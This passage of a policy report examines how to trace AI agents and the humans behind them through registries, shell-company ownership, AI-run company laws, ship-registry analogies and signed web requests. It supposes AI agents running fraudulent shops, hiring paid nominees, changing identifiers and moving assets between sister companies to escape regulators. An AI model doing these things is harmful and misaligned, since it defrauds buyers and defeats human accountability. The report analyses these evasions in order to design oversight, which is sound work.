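The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on November 12. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, according to Teige (2026) in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, but it still needs a vote in parliament to become law.

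Ansper's objection matters for investigations too. Anyone can copy a code that has no key behind it, so an investigator who found one in a log could not tell whether the registered person's agent had been there. Under the narrower design, a person's single code also could not distinguish one sub-agent from another, and a company's web shop would be outside the system. Still, starting with individuals limits the damage if the design turns out to be flawed.

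### Senator Warner's registry bill

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require large online platforms to admit consumers' chosen agents on the same terms as the consumers themselves. In exchange, companies that provide such agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules.

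The bill also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop the technical standards for limited and revocable delegation and for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions.

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) summarises the June draft. Agents would keep real-time records of their actions and could not pass on a user's authority without the user's express, specific and revocable consent. A platform could block an agent if its provider had not registered or had repeatedly engaged in fraud, or if the user had withdrawn consent. But agents would not have to give their records to anyone except the user, who could order them deleted. This protects ordinary shoppers, but it would also help users who have something to hide.

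CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a way to establish human ownership of agents. The registry would list providers, so an investigator would trace the agent to a company and then need that company's customer records to identify the owner.

The bill has a larger gap for agents that avoid the official interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not deal with agents that take over a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were the user. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority. The shop case would probably fall outside the bill, since the shop's agent sells on the shop's own site and does not act for a consumer on a large platform.

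In July the bill was pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* said the earlier draft depended on some conditions that did not yet exist, such as consumers being able to understand what their agents were doing.

### Operators who do not register

Registration schemes differ most in how they treat people who stay away.

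| Scheme | Reason to register | Consequence of not registering |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Services may trust the agent more | None, unless services start to treat unregistered agents with suspicion |
| Tiered | Legal protections that increase with the operator's commitments | The operator goes without those protections |
| Compulsory | The law requires it | A penalty, if authorities can find the operator |
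| Condition of access, as in Warner's bill | Entry to large platforms | Exclusion from those platforms |

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering agents in tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and offers protections, with limited liability as an incentive to register. Full registration also requires the operator to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and to adopt a dispute-settlement contract that both people and software can read. Courts could remove the protection from those who abused it. Werbach expects the information from registration to make insurance for agents possible, and demand for that insurance to lead more operators to register without a government mandate.

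This could work well for companies that plan to keep operating, because a company with assets has good reason to want limited liability, while an operator who plans to disappear with $18,000 does not. The bond is the most useful part for victims, since an $18,000 bond could repay all 200 buyers even if nobody ever found the shop's operator. A fraudster would not choose to post a bond, but buyers could learn to check whether a shop has one.

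Arbel and colleagues consider voluntary adoption insufficient and turn to legal mandates. Under a mandate, prosecutors could charge someone with running an unregistered agent without proving fraud or deciding what the agent "intended". But they would first have to find that person, and without a registration they would have no record to trace. So in practice, a mandate depends on services refusing unidentified agents.

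False registration may be a bigger problem than non-registration. An operator could pay a stranger $100 to register a shop's agent, and the identifier would then lead to someone who knew nothing about the shop. Checking passports would stop people from registering under invented names, but it wouldn't stop this. The stranger could still tell investigators who paid, whereas the shop's buyers currently can't identify the operator.

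### Tracking, and names that only a court can unlock

The main objection to identifiers is that they let companies track people across services. Flanagan gives examples of people who might use agents for private reasons, such as getting help with websites because of a disability, looking for affordable housing, or finding out whether they can retire. If a person's agent presents the same identifier to a landlord, a bank and a pharmacy, those businesses can combine what they know about that person, even without a name. If one of them knows the name, it can give it to the others.

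Flanagan notes that a service can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user. The risk to the user's privacy comes from the extra information that services exchange in order to trust the agent. As a compromise, an agent's identifier could work like a car number plate, which everyone can see but only an authority can trace to the owner. However, a car can be tracked because its plate is the same everywhere, so an agent would need a different identifier for each service.

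A register could produce these codes with a keyed hash, which is a hash that also depends on a secret key:

code = H(k, person, service)

Here k is the register's secret key. The shopkeeper's agent would show one code to the payment firm and another to the courier, and neither firm could match the two without k. If a court ordered the register to identify the person behind the code the courier saw, the register could compute the code each registered person would show the courier until one matched. An ordinary computer could do that in seconds for a country like Estonia, which has 1.3 million people.

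Kühlewind and Birkholz would leave the key with the party that sent the agent, but a register that has checked the operator's identity is a much better place for it.

The register is also a tempting target for thieves and for governments that want to bypass the court. A stricter design would put the person's name inside the credential under two layers of encryption, with the register holding one key and a court the other, so that neither could read the name alone. The issuer would have to encrypt the name differently for each service, because encrypted text that never changed would itself work as a tracking code.

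Checking whether a credential has been revoked can also leak information. If the courier asks the register about a credential before every delivery, whoever runs the register learns whom the shopkeeper deals with. They learn much less if the courier downloads the whole list of revoked credentials and checks it privately.

These designs slow investigations. Two hundred complaints at one payment firm would still point to a single code, but a fraudster who used ten firms would look like ten different people until a court intervened. For losses as small as $90, the register could forward each buyer's complaint to the operator without revealing the operator's name, and ask a court to unlock the name once enough complaints had gone unanswered.

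## Finding the human behind a company run by AI

An identifier may lead to a company instead of a person. Suppose the payment firm in the shop case names its customer as Harbour Goods LLC, a Delaware limited liability company. The company's beneficial owner may not appear on any public document. Fraudsters and corrupt officials relied on this secrecy long before AI agents existed. The World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011) reviewed 213 large corruption cases and found that 150 involved at least one company or similar entity used to hide ownership.

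### How a shell company hides its owner

A shell company exists in law but has little or no business of its own. One shell rarely hides its owner for long, so owners set up chains of them across borders. In this example, Harbour Goods belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands with a bank account in Cyprus. The director and shareholder of the island company are nominees, people who lend their names for a fee. They have signed a private agreement to follow the real owner's instructions, and an undated letter of resignation lets the owner remove them at any time.

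An investigator would usually work through the layers one at a time:

1. Delaware's register gives the company's name and its registered agent, the local business that accepts official mail. It doesn't give the owners, because Delaware does not ask a limited liability company to list them.
2. The formation agent, the business that set up the company, may know who ordered it and who paid. Its file leads to the island company.
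3. The island company's own formation agent may have the nominee agreement and a copy of the owner's passport.
4. The bank in Cyprus should know who can move the money.

The last two steps require help from foreign authorities. If each request takes six months, the two requests add a year, while the owner can buy another company in a day or two.

Bank records are often the best evidence. An owner can lie on the account form, but the payments show who put money in, who took it out and who pays the company's annual fees. The payments may also show which model vendor and cloud host the AI agent uses.

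The formation agent's file may not name the company's real owner. Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose files leaked in 2016 as the Panama Papers, had set up 14,086 companies in the Seychelles. In a 2015 internal check, the firm found that it knew the real owners of only 204 of them.

### How often formation agents check their customers

In the field experiment *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 formation agents in 182 countries. Under international standards, these firms should obtain reliable proof of a customer's identity.

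The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from a customer who posed little obvious risk, while others carried signs of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the identification rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. They recorded whether each firm replied and which documents it demanded, but never bought a company.

In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules much more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules made firms no more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to demand certified documents.

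The tax havens probably did better because other governments had pressed them for years to license and supervise formation agents, whereas American states barely regulated theirs. So an investigator could infer little from a written rule about whether a firm would have a passport on file.

A patient customer also gets more than one try. If each reply has a 22% chance of asking for no documents, and the replies are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of five firms asks for none is

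1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71

With ten replies it rises to about 92%. The figures are more than a decade old, and some firms have surely improved. But an AI agent can write to a thousand firms for almost nothing, so even a much lower rate of failure would leave it with many firms to choose from.

### Registers of beneficial owners

Governments created beneficial ownership registers partly so that investigators would not have to depend on formation agents. The company itself must tell the state who owns or controls it, and a false entry is usually an offence.

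In 2016, Britain opened a public register of people who hold more than 25% of a company or control it in some other way. For years the registrar, Companies House, accepted nearly everything companies sent in. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, including one who had not yet been born. Five people were listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them, which suggests they were nominees.

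Since November 18, 2025, new directors and owners in Britain have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had a year to comply. The checks should remove the toddlers from the register, but they will do less about the five people with 6,000 companies, because a nominee can pass with a real passport. Approved formation agents can also carry out the checks, so the system partly relies on the kind of business that did badly in *Global Shell Games*.

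Register entries can fail to show who owns a company even when nobody lies. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Summers and colleagues, 2023) studied Britain's separate register of foreign companies that own property. It found that information on the owner was missing or closed to the public for about 70% of the properties, mostly because the law allowed it.

In the European Union, the main dispute has been over who may see the registers of company owners. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck that provision down on November 22, 2022, as a serious interference with privacy and the protection of personal data. Several countries closed their registers to the public within days. Police and tax authorities kept their access, and a 2024 directive gives access to journalists and others with a "legitimate interest", though a buyer who has lost $90 could find it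 hard to qualify.

The United States has retreated furthest from requiring companies to disclose who owns or controls them. The Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2024, required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The Treasury expected reports from about 32 million companies. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement applied only to foreign companies that register to do business in a state.

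Nearly two dozen states have sued over the exemption, arguing that the administration repealed an act of Congress by itself, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*. A small-business association has instead asked the Supreme Court to find the act unconstitutional, so that no later administration can apply it to domestic companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* (Medina, 2026) finds that the reforms governments promised after that 2021 leak of offshore files have fallen short in New York and beyond.

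For now, Harbour Goods does not have to file a report with the Treasury because it is a Delaware company. Its parent in the British Virgin Islands does not have to file one either, unless it registers to do business in an American state.

### Companies that AI agents manage

Company registers record who owns a company and who controls it. If software makes all the decisions, there may be no human in control to record. Under European rules, companies that cannot identify an owner must name a senior manager instead, but this doesn't identify a human if the manager is an AI agent.

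Such companies already exist. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports on Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April as an experiment, where an AI agent named Luna chooses stock, sets prices and hires staff. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain firm BlockEden.xyz, describes an AI agent that operates through an ordinary American company with its own federal tax number. The form for that number requires a "responsible party", a human who ultimately controls the company. The post doesn't specify who filled that role, but an investigator would want the name on that form.

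Before today's agents appeared, the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* that governments cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, and so cannot tell which ones have no human in control.

#### Argentina

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 that would create "non-human corporations". President Javier Milei wrote in the Financial Times that "human shareholders may participate, but are not required", as Futurism reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, found that the bill requires more human involvement than Milei's description suggests. Even the most autonomous format needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

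An investigator would therefore have two names to start from, though neither has to belong to the person who profits. Arbel and colleagues support the general idea but criticise the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The bill would require the company to put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm from its own assets. But it would not create a registry or digital keys, or require the company to disclose its beneficial owners, so a victim may not be able to tell which company's agent caused the harm. The plan was still a proposal in December.

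#### Delaware

Delaware matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create a type of company called the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The state would supervise a 30-month test of it. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and its AI agent would need no routine human supervision, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

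Each AIC would have a single owner, which the draft calls its member. The member would have to keep the company adequately funded but would generally not be liable for what the company did. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and activities that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. Spotlight Delaware reports that John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, says the bill is meant to protect owners from liability for the AI's actions. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the protection is too generous.

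In some ways, investigators would learn far more about an AIC than about an ordinary Delaware company. Applicants would have to name a human contact, disclose the criminal convictions of key personnel and open their records to the state on request. Under the draft, those records would include everything the agent receives or produces.

But an application may not identify the people behind an AIC. During the test, only an entity that already exists under Delaware law could apply to own one, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals, so the owner would be another company. The draft doesn't require applicants to name their beneficial owners, though the supervising committee could ask for them. The public would see little of the file, because committee members would have to keep it confidential and, as Quinn reports, many records would be exempt from the state's freedom of information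 law.

The same definition affects victims. The committee would have to check that a failed test would not harm an AIC's counterparties, but the draft defines a counterparty as an entity. Read literally, this wording excludes all 200 of the shop's buyers.

Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells compliance software, argue in Fortune (2026) that an AIC would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". Neither is neutral, because the Secretary of State would run the programme and the chief executive founded the firm building it, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, predicts that Norm Ai's software will produce the kind of activity log the bill would require.

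The bill's prospects are uncertain. On October 26 James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. As of mid-November, nobody had introduced the bill. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, has since described it as having cleared a legislative subcommittee. Supporters expect to introduce it in 2027.

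#### The Marshall Islands

A Marshall Islands law has let decentralised autonomous organisations register as limited liability companies since 2022. Members of such an organisation typically vote with digital tokens, and software on a blockchain carries out their decisions. Legislators wrote the law with human members in mind, but a token does not show whether a person or an AI agent holds it.

### A-corps and machine corporations

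Arbel and colleagues believe a better-designed company could make agents easier to trace. In their "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), AIs would run the business, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Founders would disclose the beneficial owners, and a public register would record every change of ownership. The government would issue each A-corp a digital key, and an action without the matching certificate would have no legal effect. If Harbour Goods were an A-corp, the payment firm could check the certificate and read the owner's name in the register.

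They also expect A-corps to police themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp would hold both. If a careless sub-agent broke the law, the A-corp could lose that money and computing power, so the agent in charge would have a reason to choose its sub-agents carefully and limit what they could do. A-corps that managed their sub-agents badly would run out of money.

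Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, expect the opposite from what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. They worry that an AI that runs a company would get the company's rights but escape much of the accountability. In one scenario, which Markovic summarises, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator takes action against one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and sets up new companies to hold them. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but those laws would not stop software from running an ordinary company.

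This scenario exploits the A-corp's weakest point, since the threat of losing assets deters an agent only if the company will still have them when it is fined. Suppose regulators catch one fraud in ten and fine the company $250,000. The expected fine is $25,000, which is more than the $18,000 the shop took. But if the company keeps only $2,000 and passes the rest to its sister companies, it cannot lose more than $2,000, and its expected loss is $200. Human owners move assets this way too, but the threat of prison can still deter them.

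Arbel and colleagues can fairly reply that agents are entering the economy anyway and that a registered company is easier to pursue than an anonymous swarm. Their register could even defeat the manoeuvre if it correctly showed the same human behind every sister company, because a court could then freeze them all at once. If it showed a thousand different nominees, the court would have a thousand separate cases. A-corps might therefore work well where registers are accurate, but the British and American experience gives little reason to assume they will be.

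### One accountable human, and the paid stand-in

Although the two camps use different language, both want a human to be accountable. Arbel and colleagues want a human owner, who could be held responsible for harm that the owner could reasonably have prevented. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and answers for what it does. Their standard is stricter, because an owner may know nothing about the business.

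Either rule would help with companies that want to obey the law. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but this only helps a victim who has found someone to sue.

Nominees are the obvious way around the rule. In December 2009 the authorities in Bangkok seized a plane carrying about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons. A New Zealand shell company had leased it, and the company's only listed director was a fast-food worker in Auckland who knew nothing about the flight. New Zealand later tightened its law so that a company generally needs a director who lives there or in Australia, but the shell company would have met that requirement because its director lived in Auckland.

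An AI agent could use the same trick without a human owner to arrange it. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, notes that an agent could hire a nominee remotely to open a company in person. Punishing that nominee may change little. The post *machine organizations* on the forum LessWrong argues that imprisoning an officer who is responsible only on paper does not affect how the organisation works.

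Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Authorities could make this harder by checking whether the person has control, as well as verifying their identity.

| Test | What it could reveal | How a nominee could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Check a passport | An invented person | By using a real passport |
| Count the companies each person fronts | A professional nominee | By fronting only one |
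| Ask the person to stop the agent | Someone without access to its controls | By borrowing the password for a day |
| Ask about recent payments and decisions | Someone who knows nothing about the business | By getting answers from the agent |
| Impose unlimited personal liability | Someone unwilling to take the risk | By having no assets to lose |

The most promising test is to ask the named contact to stop the agent, especially if an inspector can repeat the test without warning. Delaware's draft already requires applicants to have the technical ability to terminate their agent, so a regulator could ask for a demonstration. A nominee who could stop the agent at any time would have some actual control, and would be much closer to the accountable human that Hoel and Aguirre have in mind.

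Unlimited liability instead raises the price of hiring a nominee. A stranger who would lend a name for $100 might want thousands if they also became liable for the company's debts. That could make an $18,000 fraud unprofitable, but it would hardly deter a group moving millions.

A nominee, like the stranger paid to register the shop's agent, may still be able to tell investigators who paid them. If an agent hired the nominee, the messages and the payment lead back to the agent's accounts, and investigators have to find out who opened them.

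## Making services refuse unidentified agents

Services could refuse to deal with agents that nobody is responsible for, which would give operators with something to hide a reason to register. Merchant shipping has enforced a rule like this for decades under similar conditions. Shipowners also hide behind shell companies, and countries compete to register their ships.

### Flags, numbers and transponders

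A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and it flies that country's flag. On the high seas, normally only that country may enforce the law on board. Owners can choose among many countries. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country with which the owner has little or no other connection. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the largest registries of this kind. These registries earn fees from each ship and usually accept a shell company as the owner.

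Since owners and flags change so easily, international rules also give the ship itself an identity. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, requires most seagoing cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage to carry a seven-digit number, permanently marked on the ship. The number survives every sale, new name and new flag. Its last digit catches copying errors. For the tanker *Soufia 1*, number 9273052, a checker multiplies the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adds up the results:

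9×7 + 2×6 + 7×5 + 3×4 + 0×3 + 5×2 = 132

The sum ends in 2, and so does the number.

Each ship also carries a "continuous synopsis record", which lists its names, flags, registered owners and managers, with dates. If the ship changes registry, the new registry must continue the same record. The record leaves out beneficial owners, but an investigator can use it to find earlier registries and managers to question. A transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds, and other ships, shore stations and satellites pick up the signal.

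### How ships avoid identification

Russia's shadow fleet consists of more than 700 mostly old tankers that carry its sanctioned oil. The operators of such ships have found ways around each part of the system.

The crew can switch the transponder off. This is lawful when broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example near pirates, so a missing signal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The crew can also broadcast false coordinates, so that a tanker seems to be drifting off one coast while it loads oil at another. Finally, the tanker can pump its cargo into a second ship at sea. The second ship then arrives in port without having visited the terminal where the oil came from.

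Some crews hide the number. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Urges Member States to Crack Down on False-Flag Ships* (2026) reports that the head of the IMO complained in November about ships concealing theirs in the Strait of Hormuz.

A ship can also fly a false flag, which is the flag of a country that has not registered it. According to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), criminals build convincing websites for fake registries and issue forged certificates. Some of the countries they pretend to represent do not run an international registry. The IMO's database listed 587 ships under false flags in November, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026).

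### Ports, insurers and warships

Ships eventually need to enter a port, where inspectors can check their papers and detain them. The Paris MoU, a group of mostly European countries that coordinates these inspections, keeps a "white list" of flags with few detentions and violations. UNITED24 Media points out that some registry countries depend heavily on fees and so need to stay on the list. Port inspections therefore put pressure on registries as well as ships.

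Insurers can also apply pressure, because a large oil tanker needs proof of insurance against spills to enter most ports. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, notes that a false flag voids a ship's insurance. Ship & Bunker reports that fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a certificate of registry, and that they risk sanctions themselves if they supply a sanctioned ship.

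Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign ship on reasonable suspicion that it has no nationality. The boarding party may check the ship's papers and, if still suspicious, search further. If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss.

Lawyers disagree about when a country may exercise jurisdiction over a stateless ship. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one theory is that any country may do so, while another requires a connection to the country, such as the nationality of the crew or the beneficial owner.

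### Two boardings with different outcomes

On June 14, 2026, British marines and officers of the National Crime Agency boarded the sanctioned tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel. In the UK government's press release *UK forces intercept Russian shadow fleet vessel for the first time*, ministers cited Article 110 as the power to check a suspect ship's flag. Once a ship proves stateless, Britain can apply its own sanctions and policing laws to it. MIR Online's *Why Russia's Shadow Fleet Is Harder To Stop Than It Looks* argues that this boarding was possible because no country's flag protected the ship, rather than because of the sanctions. Cameroon had removed the ship from its registry.

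Britain charged the captain with breaching sanctions. He has pleaded not guilty, and the court planned further hearings for December and January (Khanna, 2026, *Indian Captain Ajay Pant's Sanctions Case Hearing Concludes In London*). On December 3 the ship was still anchored off Weymouth with more than 113,000 tonnes of crude oil on board (Schuler, 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*). The government had not spoken to the owners about moving it.

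The European Union's naval force boarded *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on December 1, confirmed that the tanker had no valid flag, and let it sail on. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows a navy to check a ship's nationality but does not by itself authorise seizure over sanctions. The information could still support new sanctions or action at the ship's next port.

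### How the fleet adapted

Panama and other cooperative registries first struck off hundreds of the fleet's sanctioned ships, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the London think tank RUSI. Many then turned to false flags, which left them stateless and open to boarding. Some later moved to Russia's registry.

*CREA*, a September article in The Maritime Executive on the think tank's figures, reports that the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from a peak of 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. Over the 18 months to June, 107 ships joined the Russian registry, 93 of them already under sanctions. Before joining it, 72 sanctioned ships had changed flags every three to four months on average.

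Other ships obtained valid flags from countries with weak oversight. *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, lists Equatorial Guinea and Sierra Leone among the countries whose flags tankers adopt before entering European waters.

Detaining a ship may achieve little. France intercepted the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025 and kept it out of service for two months, and its captain received a one-year sentence in absentia. In January the ship was back under the Russian flag with a new name, *Phoenix*.

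A ship may change flags during a pursuit. When American forces first tried to board the *Bella 1* in December 2025, they said it was flying a false flag. By December 31, Russia appeared to have registered the ship, now called *Marinera*, and Russia asked the United States to end the chase, according to Just Security. American forces seized it anyway. RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* says that a genuine registration would cast doubt on the legal basis for the boarding.

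Enforcement has made the trade harder but hasn't stopped it. Schuler reports British government figures that about 200 ships have stopped trading or had to anchor, and that tankers under British sanctions loaded 28% less oil in the following year. Sanctioned shadow tankers still carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October.

Penalties for having no identity pushed ships to register, but many chose a registry that would protect them. The same could happen with AI agents. If websites admitted any registered agent, a registry that did not vet agents would soon have plenty of customers. Websites and payment firms would need something like the white list, so that agents from a registry with many frauds faced more checks. A registry should also record when each registration began, so that an operator could not register an agent during an investigation and claim it had been identified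 all along.

### How an agent signs a web request

A signed web request is the nearest equivalent to a ship's transponder. A website can usually see the network address a request comes from and a line of text naming the program that sent it, but any program can copy that text, and many customers of a cloud host may share the same addresses.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a stronger method, which an IETF working group is developing. Suppose an honest shopkeeper's agent orders lamps from a supplier's website:

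1. The company that provides the agent creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes that web address.
3. The supplier's website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The website checks the signature and records the address along with the request.

The address identifies the agent. The provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation, just as a ship can change its name and keep its IMO number.

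A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is honest, or whether anyone authorised the request. An investigator would therefore trace the supplier's record to the provider, and might then find the shopkeeper in the provider's customer records. The method does not cover delegation, so an agent would also need a credential like the one described earlier to prove that it may spend $500.

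The signature may also cover less than an investigator expects. At a minimum, it covers the name of the website and the address of the key. Anyone who copied such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The signature covers the contents of an order only if the agent adds a hash of them. A supplier who wants to be able to prove that the agent ordered 50 lamps should ask for a signature that covers the page, the type of request and a hash of the order.

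Companies began using the method before the standard was finished. The blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel can check them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, adopted signatures on July 1, 2025. It began blocking AI crawlers by default the same day, according to Crawlbase (2026). Visa announced a similar scheme that October to help merchants recognise shopping agents.

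### What services could refuse

Signed requests help a service identify an agent that visits it. In the shop case, the buyers visited the agent, so they had no request to check. The useful refusals would come from businesses the shop relied on.

| In shipping | Nearest equivalent for agents | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Entry in a registry | Large platforms |
| IMO number | Permanent number for the operator's account | Payment firms and cloud hosts |
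| Synopsis record | History of an agent's operators and permissions | Registries and investigators |
| Transponder | Signed web requests | Websites |
| Proof of insurance | Surety bond | Payment firms and buyers |

A payment firm could refuse to open an account for an agent until it had identified the operator, much as cryptocurrency exchanges check their customers. This would probably be more effective than any check by a website, because a fraudulent shop has to collect money somewhere. But if buyers pay directly into a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls, no payment firm is involved.

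The law could also withdraw some protections from unidentified agents, as it does from stateless ships. A payment firm might hold an agent's takings until somebody proved who operated it, and courts might refuse to enforce the agent's contracts against its customers. The customers should still be able to enforce those contracts themselves. If the rule instead voided the shop's sales, as Arbel and colleagues' certificate rule for A-corps could, the 200 buyers might still get a refund, but they could not demand the goods or claim for breach of contract.

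As with *Soufia 1*, a rule that permits a check doesn't settle what happens afterwards, so a law on unidentified agents would need to specify how long a firm may hold the money and who finally gets it. The law should also copy the compensation rule in Article 110, because a service will sometimes mistake a human for an agent or fail to read a valid credential.

### Where the comparison with ships fails

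The table assigns the permanent number to the operator's account because an AI agent has no fixed part to attach it to. The operator can change the agent's model, instructions and memory, or start a thousand copies, and nobody can say for certain which version or copy should keep the number. A tanker is expensive and hard to replace, so a number on its hull remains useful for decades, even though the owner can rename the ship in a day.

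Replacing an agent's identity also costs almost nothing. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, and they designed the method for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A new domain name costs about $10 a year, less than 0.1% of the $18,000 the shop took. An agent could change its address after every sale.

An agent without an identifier is also much harder to recognise than a ship without a flag, because a navy can see that it is looking at a ship. Most web requests carry no signature, and many come from people using ordinary browsers. Meunier and Major state that a website can't learn anything about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether it is a machine. A website that wants to refuse unidentified agents must therefore either guess which visitors are agents or demand identification from everyone.

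Unlike a ship, which has to enter a port, an agent doesn't have to pass through a place where it can be checked. An operator can run an open-weight model at home, and an agent that needs a server can choose among hosts in many countries. Some hosts will compete by requiring less information from their customers, as some ship registries do.

Agents are easier to police than ships in one respect, though, because a payment firm can refuse them automatically, a million times a day. The *Smyrtos* operation took six hours and a good deal of the Royal Navy's time, and Britain still had the ship five months later. Refusal can therefore work at a scale that boarding cannot, provided that the firm can tell which agents to refuse.

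### Anonymous users and small operators

Demanding identification from everyone would do more harm than good, because it would expose all the people who use agents for private reasons. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and prefer one that represents a company or a role. That works for a provider with a million customers, but if a programmer runs one agent from a personal website, the key's address effectively identifies the programmer.

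*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic, and limit how much they accept, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would serve most websites well, since their main concern is often the number of requests. But it would be of very little help to an investigator, because the website couldn't identify who sent a request.

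A sensible compromise would be to base identification requirements on what the agent does. Agents that only read public pages could stay anonymous, while those that take payments or open accounts would have to identify an operator. Publishing is a harder case. MJ Rathbun, an agent that took no money, harmed someone with an article, but anonymous publishing also protects whistleblowers. A website could let an unidentified agent publish but label its posts and remove them faster after a complaint.

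Shipping rules exempt small vessels from the IMO number, and a payment firm could similarly exempt small accounts, for example by identifying the operator only when an account's takings passed $10,000 a month. If all the orders came within one month, the shop would exceed that limit with its 112th payment of $90, and the firm could hold everything from then on. The first 111 buyers would already have lost $9,990. An operator could also stay below the limit by dividing the 200 buyers between two accounts. The firm would need at least a light check when each account opened, such as a verified phone number and a search for other accounts with the same details.

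A small operator can easily sign its agent's requests, but getting others to accept the signature is harder. Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping tools and so has an interest in open access, warns that the web is splitting into separate tiers for signed and unsigned traffic. If a handful of companies check signatures for much of the web, they could decide which agents can work at all through the lists they keep. A programmer left off those lists would have trouble competing with OpenAI or Google, even if the programmer's agent was honest.

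Websites could reduce this problem by accepting any valid signature at first, with low limits on requests and spending, and raising the limits as the agent built up a good record. Newcomers would need only a key to start. Fraudsters could build up a record too, but they would have to behave well for months before each theft, and a new $10 address would start at the lowest limits.

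## Tracing an unidentified agent to an account or a machine

An agent that shows no credential and signs no requests still leaves traces, but the parties who hold those traces usually can't match them. In the shop case, the buyers have the agent's chat messages and the model vendor, if there is one, has the account, but neither knows who the other is. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect these records.

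### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

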